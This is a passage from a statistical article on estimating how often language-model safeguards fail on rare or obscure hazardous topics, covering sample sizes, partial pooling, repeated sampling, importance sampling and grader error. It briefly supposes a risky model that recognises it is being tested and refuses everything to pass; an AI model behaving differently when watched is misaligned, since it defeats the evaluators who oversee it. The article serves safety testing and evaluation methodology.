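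These figures are for one model's failure rate, and comparing two models takes far more data. Kaur estimates that an evaluator would need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

### When one failure outweighs a clean test

One failure in n prompts is more likely under the higher rate by a factor of 2, because that rate is twice as high. The other n − 1 prompts were clean, which counts in the model's favour. The likelihood ratio is therefore:

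2 × ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^(n−1)

The table gives the shift in the odds for a test with 520 prompts:

| Rates compared | Clean test | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 times towards the lower rate | 6.8 times towards the lower rate |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 1.7 times towards the lower rate | 1.2 times towards the higher rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 times towards the lower rate | 1.5 times towards the higher rate |
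| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 times towards the lower rate | 1.95 times towards the higher rate |

A single failure is stronger evidence than a clean test, meaning one with no failures, when the failure rate p is below roughly 0.69/n, where n is the number of prompts. For 520 prompts, that threshold is 0.13%, and above it the clean test is stronger evidence. Kaur uses this to answer critics who regard safety benchmarks as nearly worthless, noting that at a failure rate of 1% a clean test carries 1.4 times as much information as a single failure.

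That comparison is less striking than it appears, because at 1% a clean test and a single failure both suggest the lower rate. A model with a 1% failure rate would produce about five failures in 520 prompts, and one with a 0.5% rate would produce two or three, so a single failure is more likely at the lower rate. A failure is evidence for the higher rate only when p is below about 0.27%. A clean test is stronger evidence for the lower rate than a failure is for the higher rate only in the narrow range from 0.13% to 0.27%.

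A failure is much more informative about whether the model can give the dangerous help at all. If the evaluator can reproduce the failure and rule out a grading error, the model almost certainly can. A test with no failures is very weak evidence that it can't, since a model that gives such help very rarely would usually pass too.

### What the argument depends on

The sample sizes require approximately independent prompts. If the evaluator built a 300-prompt test from 12 families of 25 paraphrases, with an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1, the chance of missing a 1% failure rate would rise from 5% to about 23%. (This uses a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate. Kaur recommends it over putting the effective sample size into the zero-failure formula, which would give 41% here.)

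Random selection can justify the calculation even when the population contains many near-duplicates. Cheng and colleagues base their intervals only on the random choice of which runs to observe from a fixed set, so the guarantee holds even if the outcomes in that set depend on one another. Similarly, if a log contains 200 prompts on a topic and a random sample of 59 has no failures, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at most eight of the 200, or 4%, would fail. This bound holds however similar the prompts are, provided that each has a fixed result, but it covers only the prompts in that log.

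Sending more prompts can't rule out a cause that affects every answer, such as the model recognising that it is being tested. If a risky model has a 5% chance of recognising the test and refusing everything, it will pass at least 5% of the time, however many prompts the evaluator sends. A test with no failures can therefore raise the odds that the model is safe by at most a factor of 20.

Assuming that the acceptable model fails less than half as often as the risky one reduces the number of prompts needed by at most about half. For a tenfold shift in the odds at p = 1%, the evaluator needs 458 prompts if the acceptable model fails half as often, 255 if it fails a tenth as often and 230 if it never fails. Assuming a smaller difference can greatly increase the number, to 2,281 if the acceptable model's failure rate is only 10% lower. In every case, making failures ten times as rare multiplies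 the required prompts by about ten. The assumption has more influence on how to interpret a single failure, which can shift the odds at most twofold if the acceptable model fails half as often, but rules that model out if it is assumed never to fail.

The grader affects the result because p is the rate of failures that the grader detects. If it misses half of all failures, 299 prompts with no detected failures show only that the true rate is below about 2%. Kaur notes that a stricter grader that also counts borderline answers records a higher failure rate, which can make a rare hazard feasible to test. The comparison must change too, because an acceptable model may also give more borderline answers.

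Better elicitation looks like the most promising way around the limit. In Kaur's example, a red-teaming campaign has a 90% chance of success against a risky model and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. One unsuccessful campaign then shifts the odds ninefold toward the model being acceptable. The same shift would take about 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of 0.1%. If the chances are 90% and 85%, one unsuccessful campaign shifts the odds only 1.5-fold, and five independent ones shift them 7.6-fold. These rates are illustrative, and establishing real ones takes many attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a campaign succeeds at least 90% of the time, the evaluator would need, for example, 29 successes in 29 independent attempts against reference models with the weakness.

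Even then, an unsuccessful campaign gives no estimate of how often ordinary harmful requests succeed. Kaur leaves open whether adaptive methods could estimate very low rates with fewer trials than the 1/p rule requires. The reweighting method of Angell and colleagues is one attempt, but it covers only the answers to a single prompt. It doesn't supply more prompts, and on an obscure topic the evaluator may run out of realistic ones long before reaching 29,956.

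## Using results from related topics to estimate a sparse one

When an evaluator runs out of realistic prompts on an obscure topic, any further evidence has to come from other topics. Official statisticians face the same problem when a national survey reaches only a few people in one district. They use small area estimation, which combines the district's own results with a prediction based on other districts.

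The standard version is the Fay-Herriot model. Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published it in 1979 to estimate income in US places with fewer than 1,000 people, and on average it came closer to the truth than either the places' own census samples or county averages. Applied to a topic, the model gives:

estimate = γ × direct rate + (1 − γ) × predicted rate, where γ = V / (V + D)

The direct rate is the failure rate among the topic's own prompts, and D is its sampling variance. The predicted rate comes from a regression on features of the topics, or is the average over all topics. V measures how much the true rates vary around the predicted rates. The estimate stays close to the direct rate when a topic has many prompts, because D is small, and moves towards the predicted rate when it has few.

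The model can be unreliable when failures are rare. If none of a topic's five prompts fails, D is estimated as zero, as in the Wald interval, so γ is 1 and the other topics have no effect on the estimate. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) warn in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* that the model's normal approximation is weakest in the smallest groups. Statisticians often smooth the variances or transform the rates first, but a model designed for counts is simpler when there are only a handful of failures.

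### Partial pooling

The beta-binomial model assumes that failures on each topic follow a binomial distribution and that the topics' true failure rates follow a beta distribution, the prior. If the prior has mean μ and is worth κ prompts, the estimate after k failures in n prompts is:

(k + κμ) / (n + κ)

*DIAG* (2026) uses this formula to score mathematics topics with few examples. The prior has the same effect as adding κ prompts with a failure rate of μ. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because the result lies between treating every topic separately and combining them all.

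Suppose the prior has a mean of 5% and the weight of 20 prompts, so it adds 20 imaginary prompts with one failure to each topic's results. A topic with no failures in five prompts then gets an estimate of 1/25, or 4%. A topic with three failures in five gets 4/25, or 16%, although its raw rate is 60%. The last column below gives the probability, under the same model, that the topic's true rate exceeds a tolerance of 10%.

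| Failures in five prompts | Raw rate | Pooled estimate | Probability of exceeding 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4% | 8% |
| 1 | 20% | 8% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 12% | 56% |
| 3 | 60% | 16% | 79% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 91% |
| 5 | 100% | 24% | 97% |

Pooling improves the estimate for most topics. Suppose a safeguard fails on 5% of requests about each of 99 topics and 80% of requests about one other, and each topic is tested with five prompts. Pooling cuts the root-mean-square error over all 100 topics from 9.9 to 6.3 percentage points. But it raises the error on the one weak topic from 18 points to 60, because the pooled estimate there averages only 20%. Even with 59 prompts, the estimate for that topic would average only 61%.

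### Gains on language models

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) tested pooling on four language models and a range of question sets, each divided into topics or tasks. The study estimated the accuracy on each topic from small samples and compared the estimates with the accuracy on the full dataset. On multiple-choice questions, the mean squared error of the pooled estimates was on average 30% lower than that of direct estimates, and the confidence intervals were 20% narrower. But on text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a collection whose groups are mostly large, pooling's error was 60% higher than that of direct estimates.

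Kawano and colleagues found that most of the improvement in estimates can come from good predictors. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 types of task, using about 27 questions per type. Pulling every type towards a common average barely improved on the direct estimates, which had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. The error fell to 5.9 points when the researchers also used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, and pooled more strongly among tasks from the same benchmark. An evaluator of safeguards could similarly try using how often earlier models failed on the same prompts.

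In that test, 93% to 95% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy. This is an average over task types, so it can hide consistent failures on particular topics. With 100 topics, for example, coverage could be 95% even if the intervals always missed the true accuracy for the same five.

### When pooling hides the weak topic

Epidemiologists have studied this danger for decades because they map disease with similar models. In *Spatial Epidemiology*, a map of adult leukaemia in the English West Midlands showed more than threefold variation between small areas before smoothing. Smoothing made the map much flatter and removed all the extremes. Many of these were in thinly populated rural areas, where chance produces extreme rates but a real excess would also be hard to confirm.

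*Interpreting Posterior Relative Risk Estimates in Disease-Mapping Studies* (Richardson, Thomson and colleagues, 2004) measured how much smoothing understates a raised risk, using simulated disease in 532 Yorkshire wards where the true risks were known. The researchers tripled the risk in a few wards and fitted a standard smoothing model. In an isolated ward with about two expected cases, the average estimate was only 1.15 times the normal risk. With about ten expected cases, it was roughly half the true value. An obscure topic usually offers less information than either ward, since five prompts at a normal failure rate of 5% give only 0.25 expected failures. However, the increase in risk can be much larger than the threefold one in the simulation. A topic with an 80% failure rate fails 16 times as often as normal.

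An evaluator can avoid some of this by estimating the prior from the results instead of assuming it, but the exceptional topics can then widen the prior so much that pooling barely helps the others. In the example programme, the true failure rates of the 20 obscure topics have a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 30 points. A beta prior with the same mean and spread carries only as much weight as 0.8 prompts. Three failures in five would give an estimate of 55%, close to the raw rate of 60%, but the sixteen ordinary topics would gain almost nothing from pooling. *A two-component normal mixture alternative to the Fay-Herriot model* (Chakraborty, Datta and Mandal, 2015) describes the extreme case, in which a single large outlier makes the model return roughly the direct estimate for every area.

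Both problems have the same cause. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) points out that common small-area models use one variance to set how strongly every area is pooled. Bhadra and Polson (2026) add in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* that such a model cannot distinguish a truly unusual area from a noisy one. If two areas have the same sampling variance, the model shrinks both by the same fraction.

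### Keeping exceptional topics visible

One defence is a prior with heavier tails, which allows for a few topics that are very different from the rest. The prior in the worked example gives a failure rate above 50% a probability of about two in a million, so an evaluator using it would attribute three failures in five mostly to bad luck and estimate a failure rate of 16%. If the evaluator instead assumes that 95% of topics follow that prior and the other 5% are equally likely to have any failure rate, that estimate rises to 43%, while the estimate for no failures stays at about 4%.

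Chakraborty and colleagues use a mixture of this kind for poverty in 3,141 US counties, with one variance for ordinary counties and a larger one for exceptional counties. The model put about 7% of counties in the second group. That many counties are enough to estimate how common exceptions are, but an evaluator with 20 topics largely has to guess. The guess affects the estimate. If only 1% of topics were exceptional, the estimate for three failures in five would be 27%.

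Bhadra and Polson recommend the horseshoe prior, which pulls most areas' estimates strongly towards the prediction but barely moves those far from it. For these distant estimates, the pull is about twice the direct rate's sampling variance divided by its distance from the prediction. If 47 of 59 prompts failed on a topic with a predicted rate of 5%, the horseshoe would lower the estimate by about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 19 under the beta prior. With three failures in five, the direct rate is only about 2.5 standard errors from the prediction, which is too close for the formula to be reliable. In data on lip cancer in Scotland, a model that smoothed neighbouring districts together predicted held-out districts best, but the horseshoe identified exceptional districts that the smoothing hid.

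Heavy tails do not always help. Richardson and colleagues tried a distribution with somewhat heavier tails than the normal and found almost no difference. A mixture model recovered most of a threefold risk once a ward had more than ten expected cases, but with sparse data it could smooth more than the standard model. Chakraborty and colleagues cite the statisticians William Bell and Elizabeth Huang, who concluded that there is no satisfactory solution when an area is exceptional and its direct estimate is also very noisy. An obscure topic with five prompts is in this position, and the remedy is to find more prompts.

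Topic-level predictors can help by changing the prior mean that the model pulls a topic's estimate towards. If earlier models had failed on half of the requests about a topic, the evaluator might use a prior mean of 50% instead of 5%. Three failures in five requests would then give an estimate of 13/25, or 52%.

The evaluator can also report the probability that a topic exceeds the tolerance, as in the last column of the table. This often identifies a problem topic even when its estimated failure rate is too low. Richardson and colleagues flagged a ward when the model gave at least an 80% probability that its risk was above normal. In wards with five or more expected cases, this rule caught threefold risks almost every time, even though the risk estimates were far too low. It wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of normal wards. In the five-prompt example, a probability above 75% corresponds to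 three or more failures. Flagging topics at that level would catch 94% of those with an 80% failure rate and about 0.1% of those with a 5% rate.

These probabilities still depend on the prior. After three failures in five trials, the chance that the true failure rate exceeds 20% is 26% under the original prior and 74% under the mixture with 5% exceptional topics.

Checking the fit can show that a prior is too narrow. Under the original prior, a topic has about a 0.5% chance of producing three or more failures in five prompts. One such topic among 20 could be bad luck, but the evaluator would expect to see nearly four such topics in the example programme. With that many, the model is clearly wrong, and its estimates should not go into a report.

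Cross-validation is a more general check. The evaluator holds out the results for some prompts, estimates each topic's rate from the rest, and compares the estimates with the held-out results. Those results are noisy too, so the comparison overstates the error. When Kawano and colleagues applied cross-validation to ratings of chatbot answers, the uncorrected version estimated the chosen method's error at four times its true size, while their corrected version was 7% too high. But their score averages over all the groups, so a method whose estimates obscure one topic with weak safeguards could still score best.

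The simplest defence is to publish the direct result next to the pooled estimate. A reader who sees "3 of 5 prompts failed; pooled estimate 16%" can tell that the topic needs more testing.

### Mixed models

Real topic lists have more structure than a single average can capture. Topics belong to categories, and each one can come up in several languages. A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) handles this by adding up separate effects on the log-odds scale, where the log-odds of a failure rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)). For a safeguard test, the evaluator might use:

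log-odds of failure = overall level + category + topic + language + (topic and language together) + prompt

The overall level is a fixed number. The other terms are random effects, which the usual model treats as draws from normal distributions centred on zero. The model estimates the spread of each distribution from the data and pools more strongly where the spread is small. For example, if categories hardly differ, the category term shrinks close to zero.

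With 100 topics in ten languages, the example programme's 2,000 prompts would average two per combination. The model can still estimate each combination by using results for the same topic in other languages and for other topics in the same language. Suppose the odds of failure in one language are typically four times those in English. For that language, the model would predict a failure rate of about 17% on a topic with a 5% rate in English, and 50% on a topic with a 20% rate. The combined term allows for exceptions, but two prompts provide little evidence for estimating them. *DEPART* (2026) uses a similar crossed model to separate the effects of language, model and benchmark on accuracy, although many of its combinations of language and benchmark had a single trial.

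Keller and colleagues applied generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) to simulated data and to the results of 22 models on three benchmarks, one of them multilingual. When the GLMMs' assumptions suited the data, their estimates of generalized accuracy, which covers similar questions outside the test, were close to simple averages but had narrower confidence intervals. According to NIST, the method also provides some ways to check its assumptions, and it estimates how hard each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, for instance, chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics and biology questions.

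These tests measured accuracy, and safeguard failures may fit the assumptions less well. In the example programme, failure rates on the obscure topics cluster at 5% and 80%, which does not resemble a bell curve even as log-odds. A standard GLMM would therefore tend to pull the estimates for the weak topics towards those for the others, much as the Fay-Herriot model does.

Researchers also disagree about how well such models work with very small samples. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, AISI's framework for multilevel AI evaluations, say that partial pooling keeps estimates stable with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) found that HiBayES could add bias when data were scarce, and that an informative prior reduced the error only if it was close to the truth. Both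 findings can be right because estimates may be stable but still inaccurate.

### Predicting a topic with no prompts

A topic with no test prompts has no directly measured rate, so its estimate comes entirely from the model's prediction. Kawano and colleagues describe the reliability of such predictions as an open question.

Similarity to tested topics could help predict results for a sparse one. The closest evidence comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which studied 2,390 legitimate requests that students made to three 2024 models during a cyber-defence competition. The researchers tried to predict which requests the models had refused. They scored each predictor by the chance that it would rank a refused request above an answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. Numerical representations of the requests' meaning scored 0.827, while the type of task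 scored 0.569. On average, 32.7% of the ten requests most similar to a refused request were also refused, compared with 12.3% of the ten most similar to an answered one.

This suggests that a safeguard's behaviour follows a request's meaning more closely than its category, so evaluators should measure similarity between actual prompts instead of relying on a topic's place in a list. But the study concerned requests that models wrongly refused, not harmful ones that they wrongly answered. Even near a refused request, models answered two-thirds of the neighbours.

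Evidence about accuracy is less encouraging. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that good results on some tasks in a domain gave little confidence about unseen tasks in the same domain. Removing the numerical representations of topic descriptions from Fogliato and colleagues' regression made little difference. Human judgement may not be a good substitute, since NIST found only a weak relation between how hard GPQA-Diamond's writers thought a question was and how hard it was for the models.

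A model that knows nothing about a hazard cannot give real help with it, even if it answers readily. Extensive knowledge may make the model dangerous if its safety training barely covered the topic. The riskiest topics would then be those the model knows well but has had little safety training on, and knowledge alone would predict failures poorly. An evaluator could measure knowledge by asking harmless questions about each topic, but outsiders can rarely see what the safety training covered.

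The evaluator should test any such predictor on topics with known results. One way is to leave out one topic at a time, predict its failure rate from the others, and compare the prediction with the directly measured rate. The evaluator should check the worst topics separately, because a predictor that gave 5% for every obscure topic in the example programme would be right about 16 of the 20 and miss all four weak ones.

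Until a predictor passes, the evaluator should use it only to decide what to test next. The beta prior in the worked example puts a 95% upper bound of 14.6% on the failure rate of a topic that nobody has tested. Without that prior, an evaluator would need 19 prompts with no failures to reach the same bound.

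## Sampling several answers to the same prompt

An evaluator who runs out of realistic prompts on a topic can resend the ones they have. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so each prompt has its own probability of failure, and collecting more answers gives a more precise estimate of it. But the extra answers provide no information about prompts outside the test, so an evaluator usually learns much more from one answer to each of ten prompts than from ten answers to one prompt.

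### Variance between prompts and within them

A topic's failure rate is the average of its prompts' failure probabilities. If one prompt in ten on a topic elicits real help half the time and the other nine never do, the topic's failure rate is 5%. An estimate of that rate can be wrong because the sample contains too many or too few of the prompts that can fail, or because those prompts happen to fail more or less often than usual in the sampled answers.

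The between-prompt variance is the variance of the failure probabilities, here 0.0225. The within-prompt variance is the average of p(1 − p), where p is a prompt's failure probability, here 0.025. They add up to 0.0475, the variance of a single result. With n prompts and m answers to each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is:

(between + within / m) / n

More prompts reduce both parts, while more answers per prompt reduce only the second. The table shows the effect on the leaky topic.

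| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 20 prompts, one answer each | 4.9 points |
| 20 prompts, ten answers each | 3.5 points |
| 20 prompts, unlimited answers | 3.4 points |
| 200 prompts, one answer each | 1.5 points |

Answers to the same prompt are correlated, as paraphrases in a family are, so the design effect formula applies to them too. The intra-cluster correlation ρ is the between-prompt variance divided by the total variance, or 0.47 for this topic. If ρ is 0.5, ten answers to each of 20 prompts have a design effect of 5.5, so the 200 answers are equivalent to about 36 independent trials. Even unlimited answers to the same 20 prompts would be equivalent to only 40 independent trials.

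Treating repeated answers to the same prompt as independent is most dangerous when a test shows no failures. With 200 independent clean results, the 95% upper bound would be 1.5%. But a sample of 20 prompts has a 12% chance of containing none of the leaky ones, and then repeating those prompts would never reveal the topic's true rate of 5%. The safe method is to count prompts. If none of the 20 prompts fails in ten tries, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that a new prompt has less than a 13.9% chance of failing at least once in ten. The chance of failure in a single answer can't be higher than that, so 13.9% is also a valid bound on the topic's failure rate.

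In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both variances for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem. The median ρ was 0.74, and about 80% of problems gave the same result in all five runs. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. Treating all the runs as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for claims about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for claims about only those 99.

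These figures may not carry over to safeguards. The researchers used a temperature of 0.3, a fairly low value for the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They note that their results are specific to that temperature, and leave open whether they would hold at higher ones.

### How much answers to harmful prompts vary

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four modestly sized open models, 20 times each across four temperatures. A grading model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Across all 20 answers, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. With five answers at a temperature of 1, the share was 13% to 24%. At a temperature of 0, where a model should give the same answer every time, it was still 5% to 12%, which Larsen attributes to small computing differences and inconsistent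 grading.

The variation was concentrated in certain subjects. In one analysis, labels were unstable for 89% of the 112 prompts about copyright and for none of the 15 about self-harm. A value of ρ measured on one kind of topic may therefore not apply to another.

Larsen concludes that one answer per prompt is too few. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single answer agreed with the verdict from many answers 92.5% of the time. Repeating a prompt therefore makes sense when the evaluator needs a verdict on that prompt, for example to check whether a known weakness remains. But estimating a topic's failure rate does not require a correct verdict on every prompt. A prompt with a 30% failure probability will count as a failure in 30% of tests, and such errors average out over many prompts.

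Very unlikely failures show up only when testers sample many more answers to the same prompt. The table shows the percentage of queries that produced at least one harmful answer for each of the five models that Angell and colleagues tested.

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
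| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The columns differ in sampling method as well as number of tries, because the single answers used each model's most probable words and the 10,000 were drawn at a temperature of 1. The last column is also very sensitive, since a query with a failure probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted there. A query that the model always refuses has the same chance if the grader wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000.

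How much such small probabilities matter depends on how often people retry. On a topic where safeguards fail 5% of the time on every prompt, a user who sends one prompt ten times has a 40% chance of getting help at least once. On the leaky topic described earlier, which also has a 5% failure rate overall, the chance is only 10%, because nine in ten prompts never get help.

### Two rates in the Claude 2 disclosure

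The Claude 2 results discussed earlier come from Anthropic's model card, which reports that four of 328 prompts (1.2%) produced at least one harmful answer in five tries. Kaur gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for this per-prompt rate.

A user who receives one answer faces a lower risk. Dividing the four prompts by the 1,640 answers gives 0.24%, but that is the rate per answer only if each prompt produced exactly one harmful answer, and together they could have produced up to 20. Kaur reports that, according to the card, one of the four disrupted the model in about half of its sampled answers, presumably two or three of the five. The total would then be between five and 18 harmful answers, or 0.30% to 1.10% of all answers.

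For a million requests like those in the test, this range implies about 3,000 to 11,000 harmful answers, while the rate per prompt would suggest 12,000. Publishing the number of harmful answers would have removed the ambiguity.

### Importance sampling

If a prompt has a failure probability of one in 10,000, an evaluator who simply draws answers needs tens of thousands of them for a reasonable estimate. Importance sampling can reduce that number. The evaluator draws answers from a less safe version of the model, which gives harmful answers much more often, and weights each answer to correct for the difference. With m answers, the estimate is:

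(1/m) × Σ h × P/Q

Here h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. P is the probability that the tested model would give exactly that answer to the prompt, and Q is the probability that the less safe model would. The less safe model produces each answer with probability Q, and the answer then contributes h × P/Q, so its average contribution is h × P. Adding this up over all possible answers gives the tested model's failure probability. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator works for the same reason.

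Suppose the tested model fails one time in 10,000 and the less safe model gives harmful answers half the time. A sample of 500 answers from the less safe model would contain about 250 harmful ones with an average weight of 0.0002, which gives the correct estimate of 0.0001. An evaluator who drew 500 answers from the tested model instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

Angell and colleagues report that their method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures, because a failure with a probability of one in 10,000 appears only once, on average, in the ordinary sample. The comparison also left out queries whose ordinary sample contained no failures.

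The method is also less reliable when the tested model sometimes gives a kind of harmful answer that the less safe model almost never gives. The sample will usually contain no such answers, which makes the estimate too low, but if one does appear, it can have an enormous weight. Calculating the weights requires both models' probabilities for the full text of each answer, and the researchers' version also requires access to the tested model's internals. Unlike a developer, an outside evaluator who can only send prompts lacks this access.

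Even a precise estimate applies to only one wording of one request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 queries. For one query, Qwen2.5-7B's failure probability was one in 5,000 with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording. The 45% figure is the highest of 25, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording. But that rewording alone raises the average over all 26 wordings to at least 1.7%, more than 80 times the original's probability.

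### Weighted ensemble sampling

In weighted ensemble sampling, which doesn't need a second model, the evaluator starts many answers at once, pauses them at intervals, and generates more continuations of those that seem likely to become harmful.

For example, suppose 100 partial answers each start with a weight of 1%, and two of them look suspicious. The evaluator could replace those two with 50 copies that share their combined weight of 2%, so each copy has a weight of 0.04%. The evaluator would then cut the other 98 answers to a random 50 that share the remaining 98%. If five of the suspicious copies end up harmful and nothing else does, the estimated failure probability is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%. If the evaluator is bad at spotting suspicious answers, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased.

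Liu, Didier and colleagues used the model's internal representations to group the partial answers, so their version also needs access to the model's internals. They compared it with the importance-sampling method of Angell and colleagues on three harmful prompts sent to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. Averaged over five runs, their estimates differed from the reference values by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for importance sampling.

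However, simply drawing 1,024 answers would have worked about as well on some of these prompts. For the prompt with the highest failure probability, 3.8%, simple sampling would have had a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, while the weighted ensemble estimates had a standard deviation of 0.76 points. The new method was clearly better only on the rarest failure, at 0.25%, where simple sampling would have had a standard error of 0.16 points and the ensemble estimates had a standard deviation of 0.07.

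The researchers also studied a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The best version of their method needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling. The importance-sampling estimates varied more than ordinary ones would have, so a saving of 10 to 20 times is not guaranteed.

Weighted ensemble sampling also lets the evaluator broaden the definition of a failure later, for example to include partial help, and regrade the old answers. The new estimate is still unbiased because all the text comes from the tested model. When Liu, Didier and colleagues broadened their definition of toxicity enough to raise the true rate more than sixfold, three of the four versions of their method gave estimates within about 2% of the new rate. The reused importance samples gave an estimate 58% too low.

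### Time to the first unsafe answer

An evaluator can also ask how many answers it takes to get a failure. If answers are independent and each fails with probability p, the first failure takes 1/p answers on average. Many prompts will produce no failure before the budget runs out, and for those prompts the evaluator knows only that the first failure would come later. Medical researchers use survival analysis for the same problem, which arises when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

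Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, apply these methods to language models. They train a program to predict, from the prompt alone, how soon the first unsafe answer will come. They use a separate set of prompts to adjust the predictions so that, for about 90% of new prompts, the first unsafe answer comes no sooner than predicted. The guarantee does not require successive answers to be independent, so it could be useful for studying users who change their approach after each refusal. In a test where Llama 3.2 1B completed sentences and an automatic classifier detected toxic completions, the method came close to the 90% target at every budget.

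The 90% guarantee applies on average over all prompts, and Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold for a particular subgroup. In the example programme, obscure topics make up 1% of requests, so the predictions could be too optimistic for every prompt on those topics and still be right for 90% of prompts overall. The guarantee also assumes that new prompts come from the same population as those used for the adjustment.

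### Forecasting from a small set of queries

The method of Jones and colleagues uses a small set of queries to forecast the highest failure probability in a much larger one. It relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. Let p be the failure probability that only one query in n exceeds. For many populations, the following relation is approximately a straight line when n is large:

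−ln(−ln p) against ln n

In other words, each tenfold increase in n shrinks the logarithm of p by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has a failure probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. The base-10 logarithms are −3 and −2, so the tenfold increase shrinks the logarithm by a third. Two more tenfold increases give −1.33 and −0.89, which correspond to forecast failure probabilities above 4.6% for one query in 10,000 and above 13% for one in 100,000.

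Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set, so a few unusual queries can change the forecast considerably. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, instead of the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

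The extrapolation assumes that the test queries and future queries come from the same distribution. That was true by design in these experiments, where each forecast covered one hazardous substance and the same model wrote all the queries about it. Real requests cover many topics, and the safeguard may be much weaker on some than on others. In the example programme, a random set of 100 requests has an 82% chance of including none on the four weak topics. If it includes none, the line describes only the other topics. Yet about 200 of the next 100,000 requests would concern the weak topics, and the model would help with 80% of those. If the evaluator draws queries from a list that omits a topic, even a very large set will not correct the forecast.

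Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst of a set of unseen queries, with good results. But they tested this by randomly splitting 7,725 rewordings of 309 queries into two parts. Each query had 25 rewordings, so nearly every query had some version in both parts, and the result is weak evidence about how well the forecasts work on new subjects.

### Whether to buy prompts or answers

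If new prompts are free and the total number of answers is fixed, one answer per prompt is best. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this for a different kind of measurement with the same variance structure. With T answers in total, the number of prompts is T/m, and the variance becomes:

(m × between + within) / T

This is smallest when m is 1. Prompts on obscure topics are rarely free, however. Zhou and colleagues include their cost and find that the most precise design uses this number of answers per prompt:

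m = √((1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of a prompt / cost of an answer)

Suppose a specialist charges $9 to write a prompt, each answer costs $1 to collect and grade, and ρ is 0.5. The formula gives three answers per prompt. A budget of $600 would then cover 50 prompts with three answers each, equivalent to 75 independent trials. The same budget would cover 60 prompts with one answer each, equivalent to 60 trials, or 31 prompts with ten answers each, equivalent to about 56. If a specialist also had to grade the answers at $9 each, the best number of answers per prompt would fall to one.

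A pilot with two answers per prompt is enough to estimate ρ if it produces a reasonable number of failures. Suppose that out of 100 prompts, ten fail both times, ten fail once and 80 never fail. The failure rate is 15%, so the total variance is 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.1275. The within-prompt variance is half the fraction of prompts with mixed results, or 0.05. This leaves a between-prompt variance of 0.0775, so ρ is 0.0775 / 0.1275, or about 0.6. A pilot on a single obscure topic may show only one or two failures, so the evaluator should then combine several similar topics. The estimate does not have to be exact, because precision changes slowly near the best number of answers.

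A sensible rule is to run this pilot, use the formula to set the number of answers per prompt, and spend the rest of the budget on new prompts. If no more realistic prompts are available, a few repeats are still worthwhile, but when ρ is 0.5, five answers per prompt provide 83% of the information that unlimited answers would. Hundreds or thousands of answers to one prompt make sense only when the evaluator wants to know what a user could get by sending that prompt repeatedly.

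## Grading errors on specialist topics

Sending more prompts reduces sampling error but does not correct grading errors. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real refusal failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of other answers it leaves unflagged. Both can be lower on subjects outside the grader's expertise.

### Small errors and rare failures

Suppose a grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In group A of the example programme, where the safeguard fails on 0.5% of requests, the share of answers it flags is:

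0.005 × 0.90 + 0.995 × 0.01 = 1.4%

The grader flags about 1.45% of answers as failures, but only 0.45% of answers are both flagged and real failures, which is 31% of those flagged. The measured failure rate is almost three times the true rate, even though the grader grades 99% of answers correctly.

An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can undo this. Let q be the share of answers flagged, p the true failure rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Then:

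q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

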